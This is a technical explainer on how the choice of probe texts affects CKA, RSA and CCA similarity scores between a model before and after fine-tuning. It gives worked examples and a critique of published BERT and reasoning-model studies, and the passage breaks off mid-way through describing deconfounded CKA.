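# How the choice of input data affects comparisons of a model's representations before and after fine-tuning

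## What a before-and-after similarity score measures

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a narrower dataset. For example, a language model trained on a broad range of web text might be trained further on film reviews so that it can classify them as favourable or unfavourable. The network is called the base model before this step and the fine-tuned model after it. Researchers often want to know how much fine-tuning changed the network's internal workings, which they cannot tell from its answers alone. A common method is to run the same inputs through both models, record a layer's activations (the numbers its units output) in each, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are. A score near 1 suggests that fine-tuning changed the layer little, and a low score suggests a large change.

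*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2008) gave neuroscientists a way to compare brain recordings with computer models. Machine-learning researchers later took up the same problem for pairs of artificial networks, and comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is a special case of it.

### Two matrices from one set of inputs

The analyst picks a layer and *n* input texts, called the probe set. (The term is unrelated to a probing classifier, a small model trained to read information out of activations.) For each text, each model produces *d* numbers at that layer, where *d* is the layer's width. Stacking these gives a representation matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns, *X* for the base model and *Y* for the fine-tuned one. Row 7 of *X* and row 7 of *Y* come from the same text. The score is computed only from these two matrices, not directly from the networks'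 weights.

Subtracting one table of activations from the other can be misleading. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that the hidden units of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence. A fine-tuned model inherits its units from the base model, so one could compare unit 12 with unit 12. But a layer's activations can rotate as a whole while the next layer's weights rotate to match, and subtraction would then show a big change even though the network computes exactly what it did before. The usual measures are therefore designed to discount some kinds of difference, and which kinds they discount varies by measure.

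Nearly all of these scores use mean-centring, which subtracts from each column its average over the probe set. This removes any constant vector that fine-tuning added to every text's activations. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector only on task text, meaning text from the fine-tuning distribution, and changes nothing else. A probe set of task text alone gives a score of 1, because centring removes the shift. A probe set of generic text, which resembles the general pretraining corpus, also gives 1, because its activations did not change. A mixture of the two will generally give a lower score.

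### Linear CKA, RSA and CCA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, entered the study of neural networks with Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For centred *X* and *Y*, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared products between every column of *Y* and every column of *X*. It also equals $\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})$, which is the more useful way to read it: $XX^{\top}$ is an *n* × *n* table holding the inner product of every pair of inputs in the base model, and $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1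 when the two models arrange the inputs in the same shape, whatever the orientation and overall size.

Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation (including reflection and any reordering of the units), uniform scaling and shifts in the mean, but it changes when the representation is stretched along some directions and not others. The formula also appears in other notation. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, writes it with $K=XX^{\top}$ and a centring matrix $H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$. Statisticians call the same quantity the RV coefficient.

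Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, also starts from pairs of inputs. The analyst computes a dissimilarity $D_{ij}$ between inputs *i* and *j* in each model and then correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

RSA is a family of measures, because researchers can choose both the dissimilarity measure and the correlation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original neuroscience version used Pearson correlation to compare activation patterns, then Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists of dissimilarities. Work on artificial networks often measures dissimilarity with Euclidean distance instead. RSA then ignores rotation, uniform scaling and the mean, as CKA does. With Pearson correlation, it does not ignore rotation, because the correlation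 subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average.

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step. Typical RSA implementations omit this step and give different numbers, so an RSA score of 0.8 in one paper is not equivalent to a CKA score of 0.8 in another.

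Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, works on directions in activation space instead of pairs of inputs. It looks for a weighted combination of the base model's units and a weighted combination of the fine-tuned model's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set, then for the next such pair, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i),$$

with the condition that each new combination is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model. The usual score is the average, $\tfrac1d\sum_i\rho_i$. Since the weights are free, CCA ignores any invertible linear map: rotation and scaling, but also a stretch of one direction by a factor of a hundred.

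*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a filter before CCA. It keeps only the directions of largest variance in each matrix, enough to account for 99% of the total, then runs CCA on what remains and averages the correlations. The filter is useful because many low-variance directions are mostly noise, and plain CCA would count a match between two of them as highly as a match between the two largest. The SVCCA score still does not change under rotation, uniform scaling or a shift in the mean. It is unchanged by other invertible linear maps only if the filter keeps the same subspace before and after the map. Which directions the filter keeps depends on how much they vary across the probe set.

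Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map. Those in favour argue that the next layer can undo any such map, so the network's function need not change. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to the scale of directions, and that networks from different random starting points develop similar large directions, which suggests that scale carries information. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has examples, a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every pair of full-rank representations. For before-and-after comparisons, their objection looks right to the extent that fine-tuning works by amplifying features the base model already has, because CCA would not detect that amplification.

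### One comparison by hand

In a toy example, a layer has two units, and fine-tuning triples the second unit's output on every possible input but leaves the first unit's output unchanged. The probe set contains four texts.

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Base, centred | Fine-tuned, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 2) | (5, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| B | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
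| C | (1, 2) | (1, 6) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 3) |
| D | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | (−2, −3) |

The column averages are (3, 1) for the base model and (3, 3) for the fine-tuned model, and subtracting them gives the last two columns. Now multiply:

$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&36\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

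The numerator of CKA is 16² + 12² = 400. The denominator is √(16² + 4²) × √(16² + 36²), or about 16.5 × 39.4 ≈ 650. CKA is therefore 0.62. (An analyst who forgot to centre would get 0.83 from the same activations.)

For RSA with Euclidean distance, the squared distances for the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD are 4, 16, 20, 20, 16 and 4 in the base model, and 36, 16, 52, 52, 16 and 36 in the fine-tuned model. Their rank correlation is 0.5. CCA gives 1 because invertible linear maps, such as tripling one unit's activation, don't change it.

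Now consider the same two models with four new texts. These differ from one another three times as much as the old texts did on the first unit and by the same amount on the second, so the centred rows are (±6, ±1) in the base model and (±6, ±3) in the fine-tuned one. The same arithmetic gives a numerator of 144² + 12² = 20,880 and a denominator of about 21,382.

| Probe set | Linear CKA | RSA (Euclidean, rank) | CCA |
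| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four texts | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second four texts | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning applied the same stretch to this layer for every text. CKA nevertheless indicates a substantial change on the first probe set and hardly any on the second, because the texts in the second set differ mostly in the unit that fine-tuning left unchanged. In real fine-tuning, the effects usually vary from text to text, which gives the score a second way to depend on the inputs.

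### Two models and an input distribution

The general form of this is short. Write *f* for the function that takes a text to the base model's activations at the chosen layer, *g* for the fine-tuned model's, and *P* for the distribution from which the analyst draws texts. As the probe set grows, linear CKA approaches

$$\mathrm{CKA}_P(f,g)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}_P(g,f)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}_P(f,f)\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathrm{Cov}_P(g,g)\rVert_F}.$$

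Every covariance in the score is taken under the input distribution *P*, so more data makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove its dependence on *P*. We therefore can't say how much fine-tuning changed a model without specifying the inputs, and two researchers using different *P* can correctly report different scores for the same pair of models. For example, fine-tuning changes the language model BERT more on task text than on generic text.

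Some researchers treat the score's dependence on input data as part of the definition, and others treat it as a defect. Raghu and colleagues defined a neuron's representation as its responses over a finite set of inputs, because they were interested in how the neuron represents a specific dataset. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) held that a measure of similarity between networks should ideally not depend on the particulars of the dataset, and they proposed a correction for the part of the score that comes from similarities among the inputs themselves. They are right to object to that part of the score. But the older definition is safer to reason with in this respect, because no correction can make a probe set informative about a feature that doesn't vary across its texts.

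Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that two models' outputs may agree on one input set only because those inputs are easy, and could diverge on inputs from outside the training distribution.

### What the analyst decides beforehand

Several decisions come before any computation, and published comparisons do not always report them all.

- The source of the texts. They can be task text, generic text or some blend.
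- The number of texts. Computing cost often settles this: Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, cut two of their larger test sets to 10,000 items for that reason.
- The token positions. A language model produces one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so a text of 200 tokens offers 200 candidates for a row.
- The pooling rule, which turns those vectors into one per text. The same benchmark reads the summary token at the start of the text for BERT and the final token for SmolLM2, a newer language model, and also tries the mean over all tokens for both.
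- The estimator. The ordinary CKA formula gives inflated scores when inputs are few relative to the width, and Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend a debiased version, which can also take negative values.

The score also depends on the choice of layer and measure, so isolating the effect of one choice requires keeping the others fixed. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares four measures using identical inputs and probe sets and the same procedure for choosing layers. In predicting results on an image-to-text alignment task, a nearest-neighbour measure scored 0.82 and linear CKA scored 0.34. If each measure had been run on different inputs, the inputs could also have caused that gap.

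### Fine-tuning data is not the probe set

The fine-tuning data and the probe set are both collections of inputs and often share a dataset name, and papers can switch between them within a sentence. Changing the fine-tuning data produces a model with different weights, whereas changing the probe set produces a different measurement of the same model.

Suppose we fine-tune one copy of a base model on film reviews and another on contracts. The reviews model's similarity to the base is 0.7 on film reviews, and the contracts model's is 0.9 on contracts. Training on reviews may cause more change, but the gap may also arise because almost any fine-tuned model would score lower on film reviews than on contracts.

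The *ReSi* benchmark uses a cleaner design. In one test, it trains groups of models on data in which an artificial feature gives away the correct label to varying degrees, then takes every group's activations on the same fixed test set, so any difference between groups has to come from training.

Published figures do not always make clear which data trained the model and which data was used to compute the similarity score. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares encoders before and after fine-tuning on two tasks, one distinguishing healthy people from Alzheimer's patients and the other distinguishing healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment. Similarity to the pretrained network drops more sharply in the later layers for the Alzheimer's task. The heatmaps are labeled with the task names, which could refer to the scans used to train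 the encoder, the scans used to compute the score, or both. If they refer to both, the sharper drop could come from what the encoder learned or from the scans it was scored on. Telling these apart requires four scores, one for each fine-tuned encoder on each set of scans. A difference between the two encoders on the same scans reflects what they learned, while a difference between the two sets of scans for one encoder reflects the choice of scans.

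## Choosing the texts: task examples, generic text or both

Task text and generic text make different features of a representation vary. Suppose fine-tuning on film reviews strengthens a direction in activation space that separates praise from complaint. Film reviews vary widely along that direction, while encyclopedia sentences barely vary along it. CKA weights each direction by how much the probe set varies along it, so the strengthened direction can lower the score on reviews but leave it close to 1 on encyclopedia text.

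### How the variance of the inputs enters the score

A linear example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose fine-tuning applies a single matrix *A* to the layer, so that a text with activations *x* in the base model has activations *Ax* in the fine-tuned one. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of *x* over the input distribution. The covariance between the two models is then *A*Σ, the fine-tuned model's own covariance is *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, and the general formula for CKA becomes

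$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert A\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert A\Sigma A^{\top}\rVert_F}.$$

*A* describes how fine-tuning changed the representation, and Σ describes how the base model represents the texts. If *A* only rotates the representation and rescales it uniformly, Σ cancels and the score is 1 on any texts. Otherwise the score generally depends on Σ. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove both results for a finite sample in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*. In their proof, when *A* stretches some directions more than others, the matrix *AA*ᵀ appears in the middle of the product that gives the table of inner products, where it reweights the directions along which the inputs vary.

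In the earlier worked example, fine-tuning triples the second of a layer's two units, so *A* = diag(1, 3). If the units' variances across the texts are 1 and 0.01 before fine-tuning, the numerator is 1² + 0.03² = 1.0009, the denominator is about 1.0041, and CKA is 0.997. With the same two models but texts that give both units a variance of 1 before fine-tuning, the numerator is 1² + 3² = 10, the denominator is √2 × √82 ≈ 12.8, and CKA is 0.78.

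| Variance on unit 1 (unchanged) | Variance on unit 2 (tripled) | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.996 |

The score falls, then rises again because when the tripled unit accounts for nearly all the variation, tripling it amounts to rescaling the whole representation uniformly, which CKA ignores. A probe set can therefore hide a change if it varies too little along the changed direction or almost only along that direction. The second problem could arise when someone probes a sentiment model with a thousand copies of one template that differ only in the adjective. Task text needs some variety to detect changes well.

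Because real networks are not linear, a lower similarity score on task text than on generic text has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed the network in the same way for all inputs, with task text varying more along the affected directions. Or the network may now process task inputs differently and other inputs much as before. The change is specific to the task only in the second case, and the two similarity scores are not enough to establish which case holds.

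### BERT on task inputs and on Wikipedia

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of the two kinds of text in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They used the 12-layer version of BERT, which is tiny by current standards and was pretrained on a collection of books and English Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second. In SQuAD, it finds the stretch of a passage that answers a question. In dependency parsing, it identifies the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

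They used a form of RSA. They ran texts through both models, picked 5,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in each model (about 12.5 million pairs), and took the Pearson correlation between the two lists of similarities. To limit the effect of any one unusual pretraining run, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the results.

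When the inputs were single sentences from Wikipedia, most of the change was in the top layers. The MNLI model still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the base model at its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base up to layer 7, after which the similarity dropped sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

Merchant and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied the inputs. They gave the MNLI model MNLI sentence pairs and the SQuAD model questions joined to their passages, and used random Wikipedia sentences as a control for both. The top layers again changed most, but the change from the base model was much larger on the task inputs than on the Wikipedia sentences. The paper only plots these scores, so the gap has no exact figure. The task inputs came from development sets, which the models had not trained on, and replacing them with training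 examples did not change the scores significantly, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the larger change on task inputs.

Merchant and colleagues conclude from this that a fine-tuned model changes its representations for the fine-tuning domain and otherwise continues to behave more like the base model. That may be right, but their scores could be much the same if fine-tuning had changed the representations of all text in the same way and Wikipedia sentences varied little along the affected directions. One could test this by fitting a single linear map from the base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's on a pool of both kinds of text, then checking how much the map leaves unexplained in each. If it fits both equally well, we need not assume that the model treats task inputs differently.

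### Topic or format

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and are typically much longer than the questions, so most of the tokens in that probe set were probably Wikipedia prose, as in the control. A difference in subject matter, which the word "domain" suggests, is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in similarity. The inputs also differed in form, since each SQuAD input was a question, a separator and then a paragraph, while each control input was a single sentence.

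Merchant and colleagues ran a check that bears on this. They repeated the comparison with single-sentence inputs, using only the premise from each MNLI pair and only the question from each SQuAD item, and report similar trends. For MNLI this is fairly good evidence that the pairing of two sentences is not the whole story. (BERT had also met paired text in pretraining, where one of its objectives was to judge whether one sentence follows another.)

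The check is less helpful for SQuAD because a question alone still looks like the start of a SQuAD input and differs grammatically from the statements in an encyclopedia. Better tests would use the passage without its question, and an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph with a question in front of it. If similarity stayed high on the passage alone and dropped when a question preceded it, the question would be causing the drop.

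The SQuAD result therefore supports only the claim that BERT's representations changed more on inputs that looked like SQuAD items, which is narrower than a claim about domains. Task text should keep the task's full layout, because stripping it may remove what the fine-tuned model responds to. To support a claim about topic, a generic control should match the task text in length and layout.

### Code models and reasoning models

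More recent studies make similar comparisons on models that generate text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained small Pythia models from scratch on C4, a corpus of web pages, and fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of Python code. Before fine-tuning, some of the models went through an intermediate phase, called midtraining, in which a fifth of the data was code. They asked whether midtraining reduces how much fine-tuning then has to change the model.

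One study of midtraining computed linear CKA between layers for models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using both C4 and the code dataset APPS as probe sets. On APPS, fine-tuning changed the final layer less in the midtrained models, and the fine-tuned models were very similar with or without midtraining. Both effects were weaker on C4.

The last result means that the contrast between models with and without midtraining was weaker on C4's web text, not that similarity was higher there. One possible reason follows from the covariance formula. If web pages vary little along the features that code training affects, every similarity score moves towards 1 and the differences between scores shrink. This remains a guess, because Liu and colleagues give the CKA results as heatmaps without numerical values. But an analyst who had used only C4 might well have concluded that midtraining made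 little difference.

Nor does a weak effect on C4 activations mean that the models handled web text as before. The same paper reports prediction loss on held-out C4 text, where a higher number is worse. After fine-tuning on Python, the 70-million-parameter model without midtraining had a loss of 6.15. After fine-tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instruction examples, its loss was 4.12. (The Python run also used a peak learning rate about eight times as high.)

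Liu and colleagues used APPS as the probe set, a dataset in the same broad domain as their Python fine-tuning examples, rather than the examples themselves. This avoids scoring a model on text it may have memorised, but it can understate how much fine-tuning changed the representations if the model responds to the particular layout of its training examples.

A model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training text, so there may be no fixed task text to use. Chan and colleagues faced this problem with reasoning models, most of which were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer. They had a separate model, Qwen3-32B, write step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, kept the correct ones, and ran those through both models in each pair. They also used a more general probe set, MMLU-Pro,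 a benchmark of questions across many subjects.

They show linear CKA on the two probe sets only as heatmaps. The numbers they print are for a different measure, based on the rotation that best maps the base model's activations onto the fine-tuned model's. This measure is close to 1 if the rotation maps each unit to a single unit, and close to 0 if it spreads each unit over many.

| Pair (before → after) | Training | Maths solutions | MMLU-Pro |
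| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | prolonged reinforcement | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B → Polaris-4B-Preview | reinforcement | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → zero_ppo_think_Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → Polaris-7B-Preview | reinforcement | 0.66 | 0.96 |
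| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-PSR | reinforcement | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | reinforcement | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen-2.5-0.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | reinforcement | 0.99 | 0.998 |

All eight pairs look more alike on MMLU-Pro than on the maths solutions. The choice of text also affects the conclusion about training methods. Prolonged reinforcement learning looks nearly as disruptive as supervised fine-tuning on the maths solutions (0.16 against 0.11), but far milder on MMLU-Pro (0.83 against 0.22). Chan and colleagues write that the units keep their roles in most of the models trained by reinforcement. This fits the MMLU-Pro scores well, but on the maths solutions only three of the seven reinforcement-learning pairs score above 0.8.

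These figures can't substitute for CKA scores, because CKA ignores rotation. A pair can score 0.16 here and still have a high CKA, and Chan and colleagues do report high CKA on the maths solutions for the pair with prolonged reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear whether subject matter explains the gap. The model zero_ppo_think_Qwen2.5-7B scores much lower on the maths solutions too, although the paper lists its training data as chat, not mathematics. The common factor may be long written-out reasoning, which would again be a matter of format. The probe set was also narrow, with 32 correct solutions in the hard subset used for the main analysis. That subset's token count may differ from that of the MMLU-Pro set, and unequal sample sizes alone can shift a similarity score.

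### Ranking two fine-tuning tasks

Researchers often want to say that fine-tuning on task A changes a model more than fine-tuning on task B. Scoring each model on its own task's data, where its change ought to be most visible, mixes up two causes, as the comparison of film reviews and contracts showed. It can also reverse the true order, as the linear formula shows.

Suppose model A triples the second unit and model B doubles it, so model A has the larger change. Suppose also that texts from task A have variances (1, 0.01) on the two units and texts from task B have variances (1, 0.5).

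| | Texts from task A | Texts from task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (unit 2 tripled) | 0.997 | 0.63 |
| Model B (unit 2 doubled) | 0.9996 | 0.80 |

Model A has the lower score in both columns, which means fine-tuning changed it more than model B. Scoring each model only on its own task reverses this order, giving 0.997 for A and 0.80 for B. In this example, any shared probe set that varies on both units ranks the models correctly, because fine-tuning stretched the same unit in both models.

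Using the same texts for every model does not always determine which model changed more. Suppose a third model triples the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. On texts with variances (1, 1/3), model A scores 0.60 and the third model 0.96, but on texts with variances (1/3, 1), the scores swap. Both rankings are valid, because when two tasks change different features, the question of which changed the model more can only be answered for specified inputs.

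Merchant and colleagues avoided the error by ranking their three tasks on Wikipedia sentences, with the same inputs for every model. But Wikipedia is closer to some of these tasks than to others. SQuAD's passages come from it, which may partly explain why the SQuAD model looked more changed than the MNLI model. They also froze BERT's lower layers during fine-tuning and measured how well the model learned each task. MNLI performance held up until they froze the last two layers too. SQuAD performance dropped noticeably when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped even more quickly. These experiments need no probe set, and they gave the same order as the similarity ranking. The depth of the parsing changes may be partly due to training length, since the parser trained for 20 epochs and BERT is usually fine-tuned for only a few.

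Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) also used shared inputs in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet, another language model, on four tasks and computed CKA on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English sentences that none of the tasks use. As in the Wikipedia comparison, the top layers changed most. Among the BERT models, the one fine-tuned on SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, stood out for the change in its top layers. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because SST-2 classifies single sentences, while the other three tasks classify pairs.

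The probe set could also explain this pattern. Penn Treebank inputs are single sentences, like those in SST-2 but unlike those in the pair tasks. If fine-tuning changes BERT's representations most on inputs formatted like the fine-tuning data, the SST-2 model would look more changed on this corpus even if all four models had changed equally on their own tasks. Running the same models on sentence pairs would show whether the SST-2 model still looks more changed than the others.

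Wu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second corpus, the English Web Treebank, and found very similar heatmaps. They did this only for the comparison between different pretrained models, so it does not show that the before-and-after results are stable. There is some reason to expect those results to be less stable, because pretrained models all learned from broad text, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model to one narrow kind of text.

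### Task text that seems to show little change

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, appear to contradict the pattern that task text shows the most change. They analysed five sizes of BERT on each task's own labelled data and concluded that fine-tuning adjusts representations to the task "while largely preserving the original spatial structure of the data points."

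The way they measure similarity explains much of this. The method groups the examples by label, finds the widest gap that separates each pair of groups, and uses its width as the distance between them. The task of naming the grammatical relation between two words has 46 labels, which gives 1,035 distances. The similarity of two representations is the Pearson correlation between their lists of distances.

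A representation can change a lot without affecting that correlation. If fine-tuning doubles every distance, or adds the same amount to each, the correlation stays at exactly 1. Examples can also move within their group, so long as the gaps between groups keep their relative sizes, though CKA and token-level RSA would generally detect this movement. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning does change the distances, pushing the labels further apart by different amounts and in different directions. "Largely preserved" therefore means that labels that were relatively close before fine-tuning tend to remain relatively close. This can be true even if CKA drops a lot on the same texts.

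The study also includes no generic text, so it cannot show that task text reveals less change than generic text would. It is a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning scrambles representations on task text, but Merchant and colleagues made a different claim.

Held-out task examples are safer than training examples for any claim about how the model handles the task in general. Zhou and Srikumar computed the same correlation between the training set and the test set within a single model. For one small version of BERT (4 layers, 512 units wide), it fell from 0.96 to 0.72 after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, and from 0.82 to 0.44 on a task about the meanings of prepositions. So after fine-tuning, the labels were arranged noticeably differently for examples the model had trained on than for new ones. Merchant and colleagues saw no significant difference in RSA between training and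 development examples, but they compared base and fine-tuned models on each set, using a measure built on tokens rather than labels.

### What generic text can reveal

Scores can be low on generic text too. The parsing model diverged from BERT at layers 4 and 5 on Wikipedia sentences. The top layers of Wu and colleagues' models changed on Penn Treebank text unrelated to their tasks, and the supervised pair in Chan and colleagues' table scored only 0.22 on MMLU-Pro. A low score on generic text is stronger evidence of broad change than a low score on task text, because it cannot come from a change confined to task inputs.

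A high score is harder to interpret, partly because mean-centring removes any constant shift. If $y_i=x_i+c$ for every text, the mean also moves by *c*, so centring cancels the shift and CKA is exactly 1, however large *c* is. CCA and RSA with Euclidean distance don't detect the shift either. RSA with cosine similarity, which Merchant and colleagues used, will generally change, because adding *c* alters the angles between activations.

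A constant shift is not necessarily harmless. Later layers receive the shifted activations, and the shift might make certain words more likely after any input at all. In that case the fine-tuning would leave a trace on every generic text, and an analyst who relied on CKA would report no change. The remedy is cheap: report the shift in the mean next to the similarity score, scaled by the spread of the base model's activations,

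$$\delta=\frac{\lVert\bar y-\bar x\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}}.$$

Like any subtraction of activations, this can mislead if fine-tuning has rotated the layer's representations, and the low figures in Chan and colleagues' table suggest that this can happen.

Recall that a shift confined to task text lowers CKA only on a mixture of the two kinds of text. The size of the drop depends on the shift *c* and on the fraction *p* of the probe set that is task text. To keep the algebra short, let both kinds of text have the same mean and covariance in the base model. Then

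$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F}{\lVert\Sigma+p(1-p)\,cc^{\top}\rVert_F}.$$

For a layer with two units of variance 1 and a shift of two standard deviations, the score depends on the blend as follows.

| Share of task text | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A blended score is thus not an average of the scores on its parts, so a paper that reports one needs to state the proportions of the blend. (The drop would be smaller with more units of equal variance.) Real corpora also have different representations in the base model, and a large gap between them that both models share raises the score. Deconfounded CKA tries to correct for this kind of similarity. A blend is useful as a third measurement, once each corpus has its own score.

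### Matching the texts to the question

The right choice of texts follows from the claim the analyst wants to make.

| Question | Texts | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did fine-tuning change the way the model represents its task? | Held-out task examples in their full layout | The result may not extend to other inputs |
| Did fine-tuning change the way the model represents ordinary text? | Several kinds of generic text, with the shift in the mean | The texts may not vary along the changed features |
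| Is the change specific to the task? | Task and generic text, scored separately and matched in length and layout | A difference in variance alone can produce a gap |
| Which of two fine-tuning runs changed the model more? | The same texts for both models, including some from each task | The order may depend on the texts |
| Did fine-tuning move task text away from other text? | A blend in stated proportions | The score depends on the proportions |

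A general claim about how much fine-tuning changed a model requires comparing representations on at least both task text and generic text. If the budget allows only one corpus, the claim should name it, as in "The top layers changed little on single Wikipedia sentences." A reader can check that claim, and it doesn't imply the same about SQuAD questions.

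## Structure in the inputs that makes models look alike

When a probe set mixes task text with generic text, a gap between their representations raises the similarity score if both models have the same gap. The same can happen within a single corpus whose texts cluster by language, topic, class or length. Almost any network will place two Russian sentences closer together than a Russian and an English one, if only because the Russian pair shares an alphabet. A high score may then mostly reflect the clusters in the dataset.

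### How clusters dominate the score

Suppose half the texts in a probe set are English and half are Russian. Each model has 100 units. Within each language, the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the two models' activations are completely uncorrelated. The models agree on only one thing, which is that English and Russian are different. If the gap between the languages adds a variance of *b* along one direction in each model, then with many texts

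$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{b^2}{(b+1)^2+99}.$$

| *b* | Share of total variance due to language | Linear CKA | CKA within each language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.81 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.97 | 0 |

CKA squares the variance along each direction, so one direction with a variance of 100 counts for far more than a hundred directions with a variance of 1 each. Models agree especially easily when the inputs form only two clusters, because two cluster means always lie on a line, so every model that separates them produces the same shape. Models could arrange three or more languages differently, but similar alphabets and vocabularies will lead most models to similar arrangements.

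Cui and colleagues call the similarity structure of the inputs a confounder, a common cause that makes the two models' tables of similarities correlate. They illustrate this with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network, and 20 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two scrambled copies of a ResNet-18 pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection by adding different random noise to every parameter. CKA was higher between the scrambled copies (0.99) than between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 (0.95).

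A first layer with random weights is roughly a random projection of the pixels, and a random projection onto many units approximately preserves the inner products between inputs. Both scrambled layers therefore approximately reproduce the pixel similarities between images, which helps explain their similarity score of 0.99. Using only 20 images may also inflate the score, since that is few for a layer with at least 64 channels.

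*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) found something similar with more ordinary networks. It compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on randomly assigned labels and with an untrained one. CKA was relatively high in the early layers, although the filters in those layers looked very different.

### Subtracting the input similarities

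Cui and colleagues' correction, deconfounded CKA, removes the part of each model's similarity table that is predictable from the inputs. It is unrelated to debiased CKA. The method first centres the activations and scales them to a common overall size, then applies the correction in four steps.

1. Compute $K^0$, the table of inner products between the inputs themselves, which for images means between their pixel values. Compute the same kind of table, $K$, from each model's activations.
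2. For each model, find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K$ by least squares, and subtract it:
$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$
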